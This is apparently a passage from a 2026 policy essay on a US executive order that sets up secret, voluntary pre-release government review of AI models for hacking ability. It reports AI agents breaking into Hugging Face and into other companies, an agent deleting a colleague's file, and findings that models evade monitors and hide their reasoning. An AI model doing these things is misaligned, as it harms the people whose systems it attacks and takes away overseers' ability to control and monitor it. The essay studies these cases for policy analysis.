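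A participating developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and the two can then choose the trusted partners who will receive the model early. Under the order's official text, the 30-day period ends when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe it as the time before a public release. The order doesn't limit how long the public may have to wait after that period.

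The order is less clear about who does the testing. Developers give access to "the Federal Government", and the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security share responsibility for designing the system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to examine their major models before and after release. Under the order, it is one of the bodies those three consult.

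Taking part is voluntary on paper. Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a compulsory system of licences or permits for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary system could leave gaps if a major developer stays out, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the danger. It also warns that the government would collect sensitive details of many models in one place, where spies could look for them.

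The order made only the tests secret, but the White House has kept the rest secret too. An official told Axios that the detailed rules were ready by the August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). The next day, staff went over them with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, which left researchers, smaller firms and allied governments to guess at them. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complaining about "secret, voluntary rules".

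The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government answered on 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and released none of them (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026). The rules themselves are seven pages long. One of the government's grounds for secrecy was the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a law meant to encourage companies to report cyber threats.

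The NSA's role raises a problem familiar from cyber policy, because the agency attacks networks as well as defending them. If it gets early access to a new model, it could spend up to 30 days using it to find unknown flaws before any outside defender can use the model to repair them. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models, which might rule this out, but outsiders can't check because the rules are secret.

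### Is it a licensing system?

Critics on the left and the right call the result licensing in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the government now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The controls on Anthropic showed other companies what might happen if they refused. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology group, makes the same charge. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order.

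The CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made for themselves. The White House denies this. An official told CNBC in July that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", and that all testing and meetings were voluntary.

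The withheld records support the critics on this point. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, 28 of the 30 are messages to AI laboratories that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release, and the last 17 September. The government says it drew the names from customer lists the companies had submitted, so it appears that the companies propose customers and the government clears them. That could be called collaboration, but a company does not fully control the scope of a release if the government has to clear its customers first.

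There is less evidence on timing. OpenAI waited for the government before its general release, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given it "the green light". But that was before the rules were finished, and no developer is publicly known to have refused a review since. The government may be giving approval quickly and routinely, or companies may be giving way in private, and an outsider could not tell which.

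The Center for American Progress calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order. They probably didn't contradict it legally, because the disclaimer covers only section 3 and the Commerce Department acted under different rules. Those rules did require an actual licence, though. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he announced that "a license is no longer required" to export the two models.

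It is unclear whether the department had the power to impose them. Export law covers goods and technical knowledge that reach foreigners, and a customer who types a question into Claude doesn't receive the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the law a strained fit. The department might have had a firmer legal basis if it had put model weights on its list of controlled items. A Biden-era rule would have done that, but Trump officials rescinded it in May 2025.

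Just Security argues that judges would quickly block a compulsory permit system that had no basis in a statute. Courts offer much less protection against an informal system, because a company that agrees to a government request has no order to challenge.

Some observers suspected that the ban was motivated by a grudge rather than policy. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* treats it as part of the administration's feud with Anthropic, which began with the Pentagon dispute. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes it less likely that the feud fully explains the ban, since OpenAI was on good terms with the government. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concluded from the request that Anthropic was not being singled out.

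In the Copenhagen School's terms, the order on its own is ordinary politics, much like the cyber strategy of 2003. The ban of 12 June goes beyond ordinary politics, because a government took a product away from all its users on security grounds, with no new law and little public explanation. No publicly known American cyber measure went as far.

### Where the cyber tools fit

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of models from OpenAI and Google and had reported them, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. But news of the flaws got out early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before sites were patched. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia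 Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites. Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately exposed decoy servers, but no mass exploitation.

The clearinghouse in Trump's order could help with this kind of danger. The flaws were in ordinary software, the threat came from attackers, and the same fix protected every site that installed it. Secrecy was useful for a few days and harmed nobody. Early access for defenders also makes sense here, since a bank that can search its own programs with the best model has a chance to repair them before a thief gets the same model.

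In the PHP case, defenders used AI to find the flaws. A rule that keeps a strong model from attackers may also keep it from researchers like these. Outsiders can't tell whether they would count as trusted partners, because the list is secret.

The same tools work badly when the model itself is what may go wrong, and early access is the clearest example. Giving hospitals, banks and utilities access first makes sense for a model that is merely good at hacking, but they are about the worst places to start with a misaligned one. An AI agent that takes forbidden shortcuts would do so inside critical infrastructure before anyone else had tried it. The text of the order doesn't require anyone to check for such behavior first, though the secret rules may, and a careful developer would check anyway.

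Export controls have a similar weakness. They keep a model from foreigners, but a misaligned model is still misaligned if all its users are American. Criminal law doesn't address the problem either. Under the order, prosecutors are supposed to concentrate on anyone who uses AI to break into computers. But nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had hacked other companies three times, according to Forlini. A prosecutor would struggle to find a person in these cases who meant to commit a crime.

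### What a test of hacking ability misses

The threshold decides which models the government examines. The table shows how the order's terms apply to six kinds of model. The answers are inferences from the published text, and the secret rules may be wider.

| Model | Does the review catch it? |
|---|---|
| A strong hacker that its developer plans to sell | Yes. This is the case the order was written for. |
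| A strong hacker that is also misaligned | Yes, but for its hacking ability. The testers may not look for misalignment. |
| A misaligned model with modest hacking skill | No. It never reaches the threshold. |
| A model that could help design a pathogen but hacks poorly | No, for the same reason. |
| A powerful model that only its developer uses | Probably not. The access period comes before a planned release, and there is none. |
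| A foreign model with published weights | No. Its developer has no reason to take part. |

The third row is less alarming than it looks. Hacking draws on programming, planning and persistence, so the most capable models overall tend to be the best hackers too. A threshold for hacking skill will therefore cover most of the models that people worry about for other reasons, but only because these abilities overlap. The agent that deleted a colleague's file to free up space needed no hacking skill, and a developer that managed to train a model to be bad at hacking could avoid review without fixing the model's other faults.

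The fifth row shows the serious gap. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have said they fear their companies' unreleased models most, and laboratories use such models to speed up their own research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI, so a review before release would have come too late. Under the order, a developer may ask for a ruling on a model still "under development", but it has little reason to ask if it doesn't plan to sell the model. A review that delays sales also gives the developer a small extra reason to use the model only internally.

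As for the last row, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July, eight days after the general release of GPT-5.6. CNBC reported that the model had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks thought American restrictions were "how you lose the AI race". That conclusion doesn't follow for restrictions that last two or three weeks, but the release of K3 shows how quickly such restrictions can become irrelevant to attackers.

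President Biden's 2023 order set a different threshold, based on the computing power used to train a model. That measure is crude, but it would have covered a large misaligned model whether or not the model could hack. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service sees the new order as part of a broader shift away from AI safety and towards protecting systems from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

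### Can the same access serve wider tests?

A supporter of the cyber approach can reply that the hard part is getting early access to models, people who know how to test them and companies that are used to cooperating. Once a government has these, it can easily add new tests. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) makes a version of this argument in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, and regards the order as the basis for a workable system whose main fault is that it isn't mandatory.

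Britain offers the best evidence for this reply. The AI Security Institute still studies alignment and oversight under its new name. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did. These problems can arise without an attacker. The critics who took the renaming to mean the institute would drop such work were wrong about what its staff would do.

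Hacking tests can also reveal misalignment unintentionally, as the institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra did, and as OpenAI's did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A hacking test gives a model a hard goal, powerful tools and many chances to break the rules, so it is also a good test of whether the model will break them. Even an agency that cared only about cyberattacks would find this kind of evidence if it looked at how a model got its score, not just the score.

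The same may not happen in the United States. The British institute is a civilian body that already employed alignment researchers when it changed its name, and it publishes much of what it finds. In Washington, the NSA director decides which models count, and the tests are classified. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that the White House also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian testing body, to send its results to officials instead of publishing them. This report comes from a minor outlet and should be treated with some caution, but the order fits with the White House's other actions. According to a news report carried by the AI Now Institute, the leaked parts of the rules leave out many of the core concerns about AI safety.

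Some of the secrecy is justified. If officials published their hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which skills the government fears. These reasons don't apply to the list of risks under review or the rules for choosing partners. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish how the process works. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that outsiders can't learn what went wrong with a model if its evaluation is hidden. This objection is stronger for misalignment than for hacking. Security agencies have decades of experience with hackers, but the people who know most about misaligned models work mainly at universities, laboratories and small testing groups, and few of them can see the evaluation results.

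Secrecy might even hurt the British work. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the American rules stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If they do, the British institute that has published some of the best evidence on misalignment could lose early access to the American models it studies.

American policy does address control to some extent. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security. The Congressional Research Service quotes its requirement that the systems agencies adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which is close to a definition of alignment. But the requirement applies to what the government buys, not to what companies release or use themselves, and the memorandum also directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

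In the United States, the cyber framing has mostly increased government scrutiny of AI models. This administration had dropped the broader approach of 2023 well before Mythos appeared, so the realistic alternative to a review of hacking ability was no review. Three years of warnings about human extinction had not persuaded it to look at models before release, but it decided to do so within two months of seeing a model that could break into computers. The framing has been narrow, though, in what officials examine once they have a model. The British institute shows that it needn't stay narrow, but its alignment researchers were there before the framing changed. The American system would have to bring in such researchers, and so far the public record shows no sign that it has.
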